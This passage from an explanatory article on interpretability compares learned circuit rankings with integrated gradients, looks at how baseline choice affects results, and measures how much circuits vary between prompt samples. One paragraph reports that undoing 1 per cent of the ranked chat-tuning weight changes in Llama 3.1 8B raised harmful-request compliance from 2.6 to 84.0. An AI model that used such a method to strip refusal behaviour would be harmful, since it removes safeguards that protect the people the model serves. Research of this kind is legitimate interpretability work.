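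6. Repeat from step 2 with a new pair and budget.

With three components that score 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. One training run therefore produces a ranking for every circuit size.

IG is the first step of this process. At the start, all the weights are equal, so the model runs on an even blend of the two prompts' activations. Averaging the first gradient over random budgets gives a weighted form of IG, except that the same constant is subtracted from every score, which doesn't change their order. Later steps go beyond IG by measuring each component's gradient while the other promising components are mostly present and the rest are mostly gone.

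The method averaged 5.6 for edges on MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, and the next best entry averaged 1.95. In the paper's own tests on the public data, it also had a significantly higher CPR than every other method tested, including gradient times input, IG, GIM, AttnLRP, exact patching and two older ways of learning which components to keep.

Training takes more computation than a single backward pass, but not always more than IG. In the extended version of the benchmark, Arora and colleagues used 5,000 training steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Ten-step IG on 500 prompt pairs also takes 5,000 backward passes, while the plain gradient takes 500. The older mask-learning methods needed about 50 times as much computation as the new one because they had to train separate masks for different circuit sizes. A learned ranking describes a whole dataset, so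 explaining a single prompt would need a new training run. The scores also have no units, so they rank components without measuring the size of each one's effect.

A leaderboard score of 5.6 shows that gradient scores are far from the highest possible CPR. It also means the circuits' logit differences are, on average, more than five times the full model's. Training increases the logit difference directly, so it removes whatever opposes the right answer. This counts as success under CPR, but the resulting circuit behaves very differently from the full model.

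Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and add a second measure, compactness, which counts how often a circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one and gives each tenfold increase in circuit size equal weight. On this measure, the learned ranking was ahead of IG for some kinds of component and slightly behind for others. Training with more small budgets put it ahead but somewhat lowered its CPR. IG therefore finds small circuits that give the right answer almost as well as training can.

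The learned ranking and the weaker gradient methods mostly agreed about attention heads but disagreed about MLP blocks. Earlier studies had also found the plain gradient unreliable for MLP blocks. Exact patching and AttnLRP ranked the MLP blocks more like the learned method.

Another experiment does not use CPR. Arora and colleagues ranked the weight changes that separate the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B from its base version, to find those that make the chat version refuse requests. They then undid 1 per cent of the changes. With the learned ranking, the model's score for complying with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score for following instructions fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. With a ranking from a randomly sampled version of IG, the two scores were 59.5 and 47.5. At least for weights, training therefore produced a more useful ranking than averaging gradients did.

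Learning the weights doesn't remove every difficulty with backups. In the four-component example, a budget of 2 allows a weight of one half on each component. At half weight, A and B together still add 3, so the output is 3.5, the same as for the best pair of components at full weight. Choosing between A and B therefore doesn't improve the training objective at that budget.

### What replaces the missing parts

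A circuit test must also replace the activations of the components it leaves out with a baseline, which can be zero, a dataset average or their values on a contrasting prompt. Using zero is simple but can create activations that the model never produces.

The choice of replacement activations can matter more than the choice of method. On the Llama 3.1 tasks, EAP's average CMD was 0.08 with contrasting prompts and 0.15 with average activations, a larger gap than any between the four methods in the table above. Some conclusions stay the same, though. When Arora and colleagues repeated one of their neuron experiments with zeros instead of averages, RelP still beat IG.

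The same choice affects tests of single effects. For attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and Wang found that the plain gradient's median error was 7.4 per cent when the contrasting prompt had one random token changed, 16.1 per cent when the activations came from an unrelated prompt, and 18.3 per cent when they were set to zero. On IOI in Pythia-410M, however, setting them to zero gave a smaller error than using activations from other prompts.

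The choice of output to explain had less effect in their tests. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the gradient's error was 33 per cent for the raw logit, 39 per cent for the logit difference and 41 per cent for the log-probability.

The choice of metric can matter much more in circuit tests. If a circuit lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0.1 on every prompt, its faithfulness measured by logit difference is only 2.5 per cent, but its accuracy is 100 per cent because the right answer still has the higher logit every time.

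### How much circuits vary between samples

All these comparisons rest on averages over a set of prompts, and another set can give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much edge effects vary between prompts. When they patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

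An edge can matter more for some prompts than for others, so the variation in the exact effects isn't an error, but it makes their average less precise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean, so edges with similar scores near the cutoff can easily swap places.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges with that index share about 72. Freshly generated prompts and paraphrases gave more stable circuits, with averages of 0.79 and 0.80. Resampling is a harsh test because each new dataset contains only about 63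 per cent of the original prompts, and repeats fill the remaining places.

Changing EAP-IG's settings can alter a circuit even more. One experiment on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model varied how EAP-IG combined scores across prompts and what it used as a baseline. On the task about choosing a later year, one version gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10, and the reported overlap implies that they shared only 3. Yet the first circuit disagreed with the full model's answer on 19 per cent of prompts and the second on 20 per cent, so a faithfulness test alone could not show which was better.

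Some of this instability does not count against attribution. Many of the circuits were poor. On IOI in the same model, they had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Replacing a single edge in such a small circuit greatly changes the overlap. The Jaccard index also treats all edges alike, so changes among the least important edges could hide a stable core.

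Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets, though they call this threshold tentative. They studied only EAP and its relatives, but they expect other methods to face the same problem, because every method has to average scores over a limited set of prompts and then choose a cutoff for the ranking.
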